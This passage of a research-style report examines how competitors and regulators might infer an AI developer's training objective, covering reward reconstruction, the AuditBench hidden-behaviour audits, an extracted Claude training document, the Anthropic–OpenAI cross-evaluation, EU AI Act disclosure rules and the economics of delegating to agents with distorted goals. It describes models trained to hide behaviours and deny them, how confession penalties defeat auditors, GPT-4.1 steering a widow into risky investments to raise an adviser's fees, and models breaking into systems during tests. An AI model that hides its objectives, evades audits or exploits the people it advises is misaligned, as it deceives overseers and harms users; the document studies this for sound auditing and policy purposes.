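Later methods make this ambiguity explicit. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a range of plausible rewards rather than one. The method starts with no assumption about which features of a text matter and updates the range with each batch of paired responses. The more the range narrows, the fewer rewards still fit the evidence. The method also flags prompts that differ too much from the evidence for the inferred reward to be trusted. *Learning from Failures* (2025) narrows the range further by focusing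 on the pairs that the reconstructed reward gets wrong or ranks with low confidence.

The most impressive figures come from *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Its method mixes one response from a trained model with several from the model as it was before that training, then trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. The network's score serves as the reconstructed reward. The method needs only text samples from the two models, not their probabilities. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher in every configuration tested. When the researchers trained new models on the reconstructed rewards and compared their responses with those of the original models, each side won half the time, to within two percentage points.

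Beigi and colleagues' method comes close to what a competitor could do because it did not need the original reward or any training logs, but it still requires samples from the model before training. A competitor might instead compare two successive releases of the same product, which would show roughly what had changed. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have been a good candidate because it was noticeably more flattering than the previous version. Between most releases, however, a developer changes the data, the base model and several rewards at once, and the comparison would not separate their effects.

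### Auditing for hidden behaviour

A different approach is to question the model, form a guess about what it was trained to do, and test the guess. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They then trained every version not to admit to its behaviour when asked.

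The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it had the abilities of an ordinary chat user, which include setting the model's background instructions.

| What the auditor could do | Success rate |
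|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that look inside the model, which only someone with its weights can use, did worse than the best of these. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered the rate by three to four points, partly because the agent followed misleading signals. So a competitor without the weights would have been at little disadvantage here. That may change as auditors get better at using such tools. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, three of four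 human teams found a hidden objective that led a model to exploit flaws in its reward.

The chat-only agent's success depended heavily on the kind of behaviour hidden. It found a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, because the concern showed up in ordinary answers. It found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. With one version of the model that criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation, it succeeded once in 16 attempts. A strategically distorted objective could easily be like this, affecting behaviour only in specific circumstances. If developer A's pricing agent behaves normally until a competitor enters the market, an auditor who doesn't simulate an entry will probably miss the distortion.

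Developers also have some control over how hard the search is. Penalising confessions during training made the models harder to audit, and for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, it lowered the average success rate across all tools to 22.2%. A developer could do the same to hide an objective, or would skip this step if it wanted competitors to know the objective. Even then, a model's own account of its goal is weak evidence, because a developer can train that too.

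These percentages can't be applied directly to commercial models. The researchers gave each model a single, deliberately chosen behaviour, which probably leaves clearer traces than the mixture of habits a real assistant picks up. They also trained the behaviours in through examples and documents, without any reward function, so a successful audit produced a description of what the model does rather than a formula.

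### Extracting text and copying the model

A model sometimes reproduces part of its training material, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with Anthropic's constitution. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, Richard Weiss, the user who extracted the text, first noticed the model producing fragments of something called "soul_overview". The text wasn't in the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation), so the model had evidently learned it in training.

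Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* reports that Weiss at first suspected the model had made the document up. Language models often invent plausible documents, so a competitor would have the same doubt. Comparing several separate attempts would help, because an invented text would tend to vary. In this case, Anthropic resolved the doubt by confirming that the document was real. The full constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is over 35,000 tokens long.

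However it is prompted, a model can recite only text it has processed. Anthropic had trained Claude directly on this document, which is unusual. A reward function normally scores the model's responses from outside, and the function's code and weights don't need to appear in the training text. If DeepSeek had kept R1's reward secret, rivals would have had no particular reason to expect that prompting R1 would reveal it.

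A model can also leak information about its training examples without repeating them word for word. In AuditBench, the model that praised Anthropic's staff was very hard to catch by ordinary questioning. But when the auditing agent had it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations were full of them. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the two versions that were less strongly trained not to confess.

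A competitor can also copy a model's behaviour without understanding it, through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's responses. AuditBench demonstrates this on a small scale. To create half of their models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude Sonnet act out a behaviour in 3,000 conversations, added 3,000 ordinary ones, and trained Llama on all 6,000. This transferred all 14 behaviours.

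Unlike the researchers, a company that distilled a competitor's assistant would not know what it was transferring, and might pick up a bias along with the useful skills. Models trained on conversations were also harder to audit than models trained on documents describing the behaviour. But distillation has a practical advantage for observing a competitor, because the company owns the copy and can run it through thousands of simulated negotiations without anyone else noticing. The results will be reliable only where the simulations resemble the conversations the company collected.

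### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models. They used the ordinary developer interface, with some external safety filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The reasoning that OpenAI's models write before answering was private, so Anthropic couldn't use its tests that depend on it.

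Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it expected to help with clearly harmful requests, while o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own best models, or better. In one conversation, a simulated financial adviser asked GPT-4.1 how to invest the savings of a cautious 68-year-old widow. The model recommended risky funds and cryptocurrency, and calculated that this would raise the adviser's annual fees from about 1% to around 3%. A competitor can see from this that the model favoured the adviser over the client, but not whether OpenAI rewarded it for obeying businesses, failed to penalise this kind of advice, or never trained it on a similar case.

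OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that they respected the ranking of instructions well but were easier than o3 to trick into breaking their rules. In tests of factual accuracy they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models refused less and made more mistakes. Different reward schemes can produce the same refusals, so a rival can't conclude from these results that Anthropic penalised wrong answers more heavily. For example, a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a severe penalty of −3 for a wrong answer would lead a model to decline whenever it was less than 75% sure. Rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0 would lead it to decline in the same cases, with no penalty for errors.

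Neither company tried to infer the other's training objective in its report. Both reports cover what the models do in deliberately difficult situations, and both warn against exact comparisons. For most purposes, a competitor would find information about this behavior more useful than the training objective.

### Predicting without knowing the reward

Developer B, deciding whether to enter A's market, only needs to know whether A's agent will cut its price. Any reward that fits the agent's behaviour and predicts this correctly will do. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that identifying a reward uniquely is often unnecessary, because all the candidates may lead to the same result. B can ignore c(x), any potential-based bonuses and the scale of the reward. It might not even need inverse reinforcement learning if it could watch A's agent respond to earlier entrants.

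However, B's entry itself changes the agent's circumstances. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* warns that two rewards can produce identical outputs in training but very different behaviour under new conditions. The following example uses two possible rewards for a sales agent that can hold out for a high price or offer a modest one that customers always accept.

| | Rewarded for sales | Rewarded partly for holding firm |
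|---|---|---|
| Sale at the high price | 10 | 6 |
| Agent holds out and the customer leaves | 0 | 4 |
| Sale at the modest price | 3 | 3 |
| Average from holding out if half of customers accept | 5 | 5 |
| Average from holding out if one in ten accepts | 1 | 4.2 |

Before B enters, half of the customers accept the high price. Holding out is worth 5 under either reward and the modest price is worth 3, so both agents hold out, and B would see no difference between them however long it watched. Once B offers an alternative, only one customer in ten accepts A's high price. The agent rewarded for sales switches to the modest price and competes with B, while the agent rewarded partly for holding firm keeps holding out and leaves most of the customers to B.

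Skalse and colleagues prove a very general version of this. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, then past behaviour doesn't limit what the inferred reward implies about actions whose consequences have changed. The theorem allows for every conceivable reward, including many that no developer would write, so B can do better by assuming that A's goal is fairly simple. Still, the theorem means that B's observations are least informative about the decision B cares about most.

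B could create the new circumstances on a small scale. If A sells access to the agent, or B has distilled a copy, B can simulate an entry and see how the agent reacts. A pricing agent that A uses only internally is harder to test because B sees only its prices. B might then enter one region first and watch the agent's response, but this risks starting the price war B was trying to avoid.

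## What can regulators demand to see, and does it reach competitors?

The European Commission has the clearest legal right to ask about a training objective. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude) must write down what it designed the model to optimise for. It must give this description to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on request. The description can be quite short, though, and officials must keep it confidential, so competitors have no right to see it.

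### What the developer has to write down

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The duties apply to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. They can also apply to a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product it sells. Developer A from the pricing example probably could not avoid these duties just because customers never deal with its pricing agent directly.

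Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, provides a form for it. Oliver and Bommasani led the group responsible for the Code's transparency chapter. One box on the form is for a general description of the training process, including "what the model is designed to optimise for", with a recommended length of 400 words. In another box, of about 200 words, the developer explains how and why it made its main design choices.

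The form's sample answer describes a model that learned to predict the next word using the standard pretraining loss, then went through ten rounds of training on human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful. That description would fit a great many chatbots. It omits the instructions the human judges followed and the size of the drift penalty β. It is about as detailed as the five-sentence answer that earns full marks in Stanford's transparency index.

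A developer could disclose much more in 400 words. Mistral's whole reward for Magistral, including the length penalty, can be described in fewer than 100 words. But a company like Anthropic, with many objectives at each stage, could not list them all with their weights in 400 words, and a "general description" does not seem to require it.

The form works better for the kind of goal that matters in the pricing example. A could easily write "Our agent maximises market share" in the first box, and in the second it would have to explain why it chose market share over profit. If A wrote "profit" instead, it would be giving the AI Office false information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, every formal request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

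The European Commission says that developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from the documentation requirement, unless the model is advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk". To qualify, they have to publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information about its use, but they don't have to publish the reward specification. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

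This second exception could matter a lot for distorted objectives. By DeepSeek's own figures, its later training of R1 cost about 5% as much as the base model. If A built its pricing agent by training another company's model to win market share, it would probably stay far below the threshold. These rules would then not require A to document the new objective, and the original developer might not know about it.

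### Reports on the most advanced models

The Commission presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For these models, the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds a second document, the Model Report. Developers who have signed the chapter give the report to the AI Office unprompted, by the time they release the model. They may redact it only where national security law requires them to.

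The Model Report must include a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave: its principles, how it should rank them against instructions, what it should refuse, and its system prompt. It also describes, at a high level, the training method and the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months. A competitor would probably find those plans more valuable than the specification, which OpenAI and Anthropic already largely publish. If further training materially changes the model's behaviour, the developer must update the report and share the new version within five business days of approving it.

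None of this guarantees a description of the reward. A developer could list rewards for refusing dangerous requests among the safety measures in its report, but the chapter does not require the formula or its weights. A Model Report for GPT-4o could have included OpenAI's rule against flattery without mentioning the thumbs-up signal.

How complete the specification must be is also open to interpretation. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the specification is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a developer has dealt properly with systemic risks. On this reading, the developer must include every intended behaviour that could significantly affect those risks and can leave out the rest.

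An aggressive pricing goal might fall on either side of this line. The safety chapter lists a tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk, and economic security among the things at stake. The AI Office could cite these passages if a very capable model were trained to drive competitors out of several markets. Its case would be much weaker if a single coding service cut its prices.

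Chan also suggests how officials could notice that something is missing. A company that advertises its model's ability to work alone presumably has intentions about how independently the model should act. Descriptions of how the company generates and filters its training data may reveal traits it wants the model to have. The AI Office could also compare the system prompts it receives with those outsiders have extracted from the product. Competitors can do some of this too, since the advertisements and extracted prompts are public.

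According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, X has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and Chan expects the Code to serve as a benchmark for them too.

### Who may read the documents

Companies that build products on a general-purpose model receive a separate set of information covering the model's intended tasks, size, architecture and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The legal list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, has no item on what the model optimises for. On the Code's form, the box about the training process is marked for the AI Office and national authorities, but not for these companies.

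A competitor could get this package by building a product on the model. It could then ask for any other information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and would normally get an answer within 14 days. For example, it might argue that it needs to know about any reward for short answers because its customers want long ones. But the developer can invoke trade secret protection, and a description of the model's behaviour would usually be enough for the competitor's purposes as a customer.

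Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office if they suspect that its developer has broken the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) notes that a well-supported complaint could lead to a formal request for information. The developer would reply to the AI Office, so the complainant might cause an investigation into a competitor's training objective without learning what that objective was.

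National authorities have to go through the AI Office to get a general-purpose model's documentation. They have more direct power over AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Article 74 lets them see such a system's source code if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted tests and document reviews or found them insufficient.

Everyone who receives information from the form must store it securely and protect any trade secrets and confidential business information. Oliver and Bommasani add that a request must state its purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary for that purpose. Reward functions probably count as protected information. Maienza observes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive advantage often lies in how the developer trained it, which is why developers increasingly rely on trade secrets.

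Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that claims of trade secrecy can make the Act harder to enforce. But such claims are a stronger argument against publication than against an official request. Under the safety chapter, the AI Office gets the full Model Report, while the public gets at most a summary from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. The duty of confidentiality binds the officials but does not stop A from publishing its own answer if it wants B to know that A's agent is seeking market share.

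### What the Commission has asked for so far

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand the documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's API or by other technical means, "including source code". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

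The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. It makes the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). For these systems, officials can also interview people and inspect the company's premises, according to Mondaq. This could help in a case like A's, because a model's documentation may describe only its general training, and A added the pricing goal when it turned the model into an agent.

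The AI Office sent its first formal requests within weeks, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be too late, since *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on the 26th. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

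The requests covered copyright, including the summaries of training data that developers must publish. They also covered safety and security, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists questions about preventing model theft, giving outside evaluators access, acting on their advice and monitoring how people use a model after release. No public account mentions a question about training objectives.

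The AI Office may still have asked. The Commission has not published the requests, and developers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their systemic-risk duties. The Commission also prefers to begin informally, and its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes technical "compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice. Officials could have learned a good deal about rewards in these private conversations.

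They may not have had much time to study them, though. The AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and they deal with every advanced model on the EU market. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The United States and China

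American state laws focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing such risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, restrictions on its use and the results of their risk assessments. Neither document has to describe a reward function. Developers may also remove trade secrets from the published text. If they do, they must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

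New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, closely follows California's law. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. The act does not add a duty to publish training objectives.

Federal agencies can sometimes ask more specific questions under older laws. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how they make money from user engagement. This comes close to asking what the companies optimise for. Federal law forbids the agency to publish trade secrets it obtains this way.

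China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company under inspection to explain its algorithm, training data and labelling rules. Labelling rules include the instructions that human graders follow, so an inspector can ask for something like the manuals that Scale AI left open on the web. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

### Could an inspector confirm the objective?

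The table shows what different observers can obtain under EU law. It leaves out whatever developers choose to publish.

| Observer | Specification | Reward design | Reward code | Model weights | Training logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, including competitors | Public summary at most, for some advanced models | No right found | No right found | No right found | No right found |
| Companies building on the model | Intended tasks and use policy | No right found | No right found | No right found | No right found |
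| National authorities | Intended uses, on request | General description, on request | Possibly on request, for high-risk systems | No right found | No right found |
| AI Office | Sent with the Model Report; otherwise on request | On request | Possibly on request | Possibly on request | Possibly on request |

The entries for the AI Office say "possibly" because of the Act's wording. Article 92 provides for access to the model, including source code. The program that scored the model's responses during training is not part of the finished model, so a developer could argue that the article does not cover it. The AI Office might instead request the program and the logs as additional information under Article 91, if it could show that it needed them.

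An inspector would need the training logs, because documentation alone cannot show that a developer used the objective it describes. Suppose Mistral had submitted the reward for Magistral. The inspector could score a sample of responses from the logs with the submitted rule and compare the results with the scores Mistral recorded. A correct answer in the right format and language, well below the maximum length, should have scored 1.1. If some of these answers had scored 1.3, the training must have included another reward, and the inspector could look for what those answers had in common. If a reward model or another AI system graded the responses, the inspector would also need that system and its instructions.

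The logs could be false or incomplete. To check them, the inspector could restart training from a saved copy of the model, run it for a few steps with the declared reward, and see whether the result resembled the next saved copy. The copies would rarely match exactly, because small rounding differences between processors add up. The check also wouldn't reveal a later stage of training that the developer had left out of the logs. Records of computing time might, but only if the stage was long enough to notice, and another four hours would have added only 5% to R1's final training.

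The inspector would then have to establish that the model from the logs is the one that customers use. The Code's form has a box for this, where a developer that distributes its model as a file can enter a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. A developer that offers the model as an online service can enter just a web address, which does not identify the version behind it, so the inspector would need access to the developer's servers.

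An inspector with the complete reward code still could not rule out a hidden goal, because a developer can also instil one through examples, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. To find A's market-share goal, the inspector would also have to examine the training conversations, and should preferably test how the agent reacts to a new competitor.

It would be easier to check a training run while it was happening. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside the laboratories. That would help here only if the evaluators could see the reward code and the logs. The EU's rules mostly provide for checks after training. Neither the form nor the safety chapter's list of additional records mentions training logs or intermediate copies of the model, so a developer might have deleted both before anyone asked for them.

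An employee may be the best source in that case. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's secure inbox, where engineers, contractors and others who work with developers can report violations and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Someone who helped write the reward could tell the AI Office that the documentation was wrong and where to find the proof.

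## Why could it pay to give an agent a distorted goal that rivals can see?

In economists' models of owners and managers, an owner who cares only about profit can often earn more by giving the manager a different goal, provided that rivals know about it. AI developers could meet that condition if a trusted inspector confirmed and published what every developer's agent was trained to pursue. Developer B would then know, for example, that developer A's pricing agent really seeks market share. The best goal depends on how rivals react, and if every owner distorts the manager's goal, they can all end up poorer.

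### Schelling's agents

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling points out that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, as long as the other side can see that they are. The agent may also have its own incentives, which can make its threats more credible. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

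Later in the book, Schelling gives a small numerical example. B picks left or right, then A sees the move and picks up or down. The table shows what each receives, and what an agent would receive if A handed the decision to it.

| | B picks left | B picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **A or its agent picks up** | A 5, B 3, agent 2 | A 0, B 2, agent 1 |
| **A or its agent picks down** | A 0, B 4, agent 1 | A 1, B 5, agent 0 |

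If A decides for itself, it will answer left with up and right with down. B can predict this, so it picks right and gets 5, while A gets only 1. The agent, however, does better by choosing up whichever move B makes. B then gets 3 from left and 2 from right, so it picks left, and A gets 5. Even if A has to pay the agent's 2, it keeps 3.

If B picked right anyway, A would want to take the decision back, since up would earn it nothing and down would earn it 1. So the arrangement works only if B knows A can't do this. Schelling describes commitments in general as "visibly and irreversibly" reducing some of one's own payoffs. Commitments can also backfire, because two sides that bind themselves to incompatible positions may never reach an agreement.

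### From bargaining to markets

In 1985 the economist John Vickers built a formal model of delegation by competing firms. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) followed with closely related models. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) explains that all three models have the same two stages. First, each owner decides how much weight the manager's pay gives to revenue and to costs. Then the managers compete, each trying to maximise their own pay.

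The models assume that each manager sees the rival's contract, believes it, and knows that it will stay in force while they compete. Fershtman and Judd defend this assumption by noting that firms rarely change managers' contracts, and that managers who competed long enough would learn each other's incentives anyway. In their model, every owner also wants rivals to know its manager's incentives.

A distorted contract costs the owner no more in wages than an ordinary one. An owner who adds a bonus for sales can lower the fixed salary until the manager expects to earn just what another employer would pay. The calculations below therefore don't subtract managers' pay from the firms' profits.

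### When firms choose quantities

Suppose two firms make identical products at no cost. Each manager decides how much to produce, and the price depends on the total:

price = 60 − q1 − q2

Owner i rewards its manager for the firm's profit plus a bonus of L_i for each unit sold. The manager therefore maximises

(60 − q_i − q_j + L_i) × q_i

An extra unit brings in the price and the bonus, but it also lowers the price of every unit the firm sells by 1. The manager keeps expanding until these effects balance, which happens when

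q_i = (60 + L_i − q_j)/2

So a manager who expects the rival to produce one more unit will produce half a unit less. Solving the two managers' equations together gives

q_i = (60 + 2L_i − L_j)/3

Without bonuses, each manager produces 20, the price is 20 and each firm earns 400.

If only owner 1 offers a bonus, its profit is (60 − L_1)(60 + 2L_1)/9, which is highest when L_1 is 15. Manager 1 then produces 30, manager 2 cuts back to 15, and the price falls to 15. Firm 1 earns 450 and firm 2 earns 225. Firm 1 earns as much as it would if it could fix its output first and firm 2 then had to adapt.

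Firm 1 gains only because manager 2 cuts back. If manager 2 didn't know about the bonus and kept producing 20, the price would be 10 and firm 1 would earn 300, less than the 400 it earned before the bonus.

Owner 2 has the same opportunity. For any bonus L_j that the rival offers, an owner's best bonus is

L_i = 15 − L_j/4

If one owner offers a bonus of 15, for example, the other's best reply is to offer 11.25. Both owners are satisfied with their choice only when each offers 12. Each manager then produces 24, the price is 12 and each firm earns 288.

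Both firms would be better off if neither offered a bonus, but neither can gain by dropping its own. The table shows the profits of firm 1 and firm 2, in that order, when each owner offers either 12 or nothing.

| | Firm 2 offers no bonus | Firm 2 offers a bonus of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 offers no bonus** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Firm 1 offers a bonus of 12** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

If firm 2 offers no bonus, firm 1 earns 448 by offering one and 400 by not. If firm 2 does offer a bonus, firm 1 earns 288 by offering one and 256 by not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more by offering a bonus, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither offers one than if both do.

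Fershtman and Judd's general formulas show that mutual distortion lowers profits by 28% whenever firms have the same costs and demand is a straight line, not just with the numbers used here. Customers benefit because the price falls, from 20 to 12 in the example. If one firm has lower costs than the other, its share of production also rises, which lowers the average cost of production across the market.

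The distortion can be large. Fershtman and Judd express it as weights on profit and revenue instead of a bonus per unit. If each unit cost 20 to make and customers were willing to pay 20 more for it, the bonus of 12 would correspond to a weight of 40% on profit and 60% on revenue. If both figures were 10 instead of 20, the weight on profit would be −20%, so an owner who wants only profit would be penalising its manager for making it.

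Distortion matters most when there are only a few competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it offers no bonus. In this market the equilibrium bonus is 12 with two or three firms and about 5.3 with ten. Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows without limit.

An owner can also protect itself by making its manager less flexible. If owner 2 ordered its manager to produce 20 units whatever happened, owner 1 could not gain from a bonus, because its own best output would also be 20. Fershtman and Judd acknowledge that owners who knew the level of demand in advance might both give such orders and keep their 400. They argue that real owners are uncertain about demand and want managers who can adjust to it. Such managers will also adjust to a rival's incentives.

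### When firms choose prices

Now suppose the firms sell somewhat different products, again at no cost, and each manager sets a price. Firm i sells

q_i = 12 − 2p_i + p_j

Each firm loses two sales for every 1 it adds to its own price, and gains one sale for every 1 its rival adds. A manager who maximises profit charges (12 + p_j)/4, where p_j is the rival's price. Both managers therefore charge 4, and each firm sells 8 units and earns 32.

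In this market, a manager responds to a price rise of 1 by raising their own price by 0.25. Each owner wants the rival to charge more, so it wants a manager who will charge more too. It can create one by deducting a penalty t_i from the manager's reward for each unit sold. The manager treats the penalty as a cost and charges

p_i = (12 + 2t_i + p_j)/4

If only owner 1 does this, its best penalty is about 0.54. Firm 1 then charges 4.29 and earns 32.1, while firm 2 charges 4.07 and earns 33.2. Owner 1 gains a little, but its rival gains more because firm 2 raises its price less and picks up some of firm 1's customers.

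When both owners use a penalty, each takes into account that adding 1 to its own price adds 0.25 to the rival's. The best price for owner i then satisfies

12 − 4p_i + p_j + p_i/4 = 0

The last term is the extra revenue from the rival's response. In equilibrium, both firms charge 48/11, or about 4.36, and the penalty that produces this price is 6/11, or about 0.55. Each firm sells 7.64 units and earns about 33.3. Both owners earn more than they would with undistorted managers, but less than the 36 they would each earn if they colluded perfectly and charged 6.

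| | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's response to a more aggressive manager | Produces less | Cuts its price |
| Equilibrium distortion | Bonus of 12 per sale | Penalty of about 0.55 per sale |
| Price without and with distortion | 20 and 12 | 4 and 4.36 |
| Profit without and with distortion | 400 and 288 | 32 and 33.3 |

Economists call the quantities in the first market strategic substitutes, because when one firm produces more, the other produces less. The prices in the second are strategic complements, because when one firm raises its price, the other does too. Sklivas broadly agrees with Fershtman and Judd that delegation moves firms that choose quantities towards perfect competition, and firms that choose prices towards collusion.

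In the earlier pricing example, A benefited from an aggressive agent even though the firms competed on price, because B had not yet entered the market and its best response to an expected price war was to stay out. If B were already established, A would do better with an agent that was slightly reluctant to make sales. It would then be a mistake for A to announce that its agent maximises market share, at least if that were true.

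### What other contracts could achieve

So far, each manager's reward has depended only on their own firm. Miller and Pazgal let owners reward or penalise managers for the rival's profit as well. They show that price competition and quantity competition then have the same outcome if demand is linear and costs are constant.

In the second market above, the price would be 4 if undistorted managers chose prices and 4.8 if they chose quantities. If owners can put a weight on the rival's profit, they choose plus one third for managers who set prices and minus one fifth for managers who set quantities. The price is then 4.5 in both cases. The type of competition still determines whether an owner wants a gentle or an aggressive manager, but it no longer affects the price. Fershtman and Judd note that it might be illegal to pay a manager for increasing a competitor's profit, since this would clearly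 help the firms collude.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) gives a much more general result. If contracts are common knowledge, any Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the contracts, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. The players here are the firms, so customers' losses don't count.

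In the quantity market, the firms' combined profit is highest when each produces 15, which gives a price of 30 and a profit of 450 each. Without suitable contracts, a manager who expected the rival to produce 15 could produce 22.5 and earn the firm about 506, so this outcome would not last. According to the 1991 result, the owners can choose visible contracts that make producing 15 each the only equilibrium. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* also finds that visible contracts can sustain the maximum joint profit, even when owners can renegotiate them before they become common knowledge.

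Visible contracts can therefore lead to profits of 288 or 450 in the same market, depending on which contracts the owners can write. The 1991 result also covers very unequal outcomes. If one firm produces 20 and the other 10, they earn 600 and 300, which is also Pareto-optimal. So the theorem describes what visible contracts make possible, but is of little help in predicting which outcome the firms would reach.

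### Experiments with visible contracts

The models also assume that a manager who sees an aggressive rival will calmly give way. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested this in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, using the quantity market described above and 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each firm had one student owner and one student manager. At the start of each of 15 "years", the owners decided whether to offer a bonus of 12. Everyone in the market saw both contracts, and each manager then chose to produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units.

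The experiment had three versions. In one, the same two firms competed throughout, and their managers chose output four times a year. In another, each firm faced a randomly chosen rival every year, but managers still made four choices. The third, which Huck and colleagues added to give the theory its best chance, had random rivals and one choice a year.

In theory, every owner should have offered the bonus, but owners did so in 17.8%, 16.1% and 26.7% of cases. In the version with random rivals and four choices a year, no owner offered it in the last five years.

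The owners had good reason to avoid it. In theory, a manager without a bonus should have cut output to 16 units when facing a manager who had one, but these managers produced between 20.6 and 23 units on average. The working-paper version, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), also gives the owners' average profits. The profits in the theory column differ slightly from those calculated above because the researchers rounded them.

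| | Theory | Same rival, four choices a year | Random rival, four choices a year | Random rival, one choice a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with a bonus, against a rival without | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| Output without a bonus, against a rival with one | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| Profit if neither owner offers a bonus | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Profit from being the only owner to offer one | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
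| Profit from being the only owner not to offer one | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
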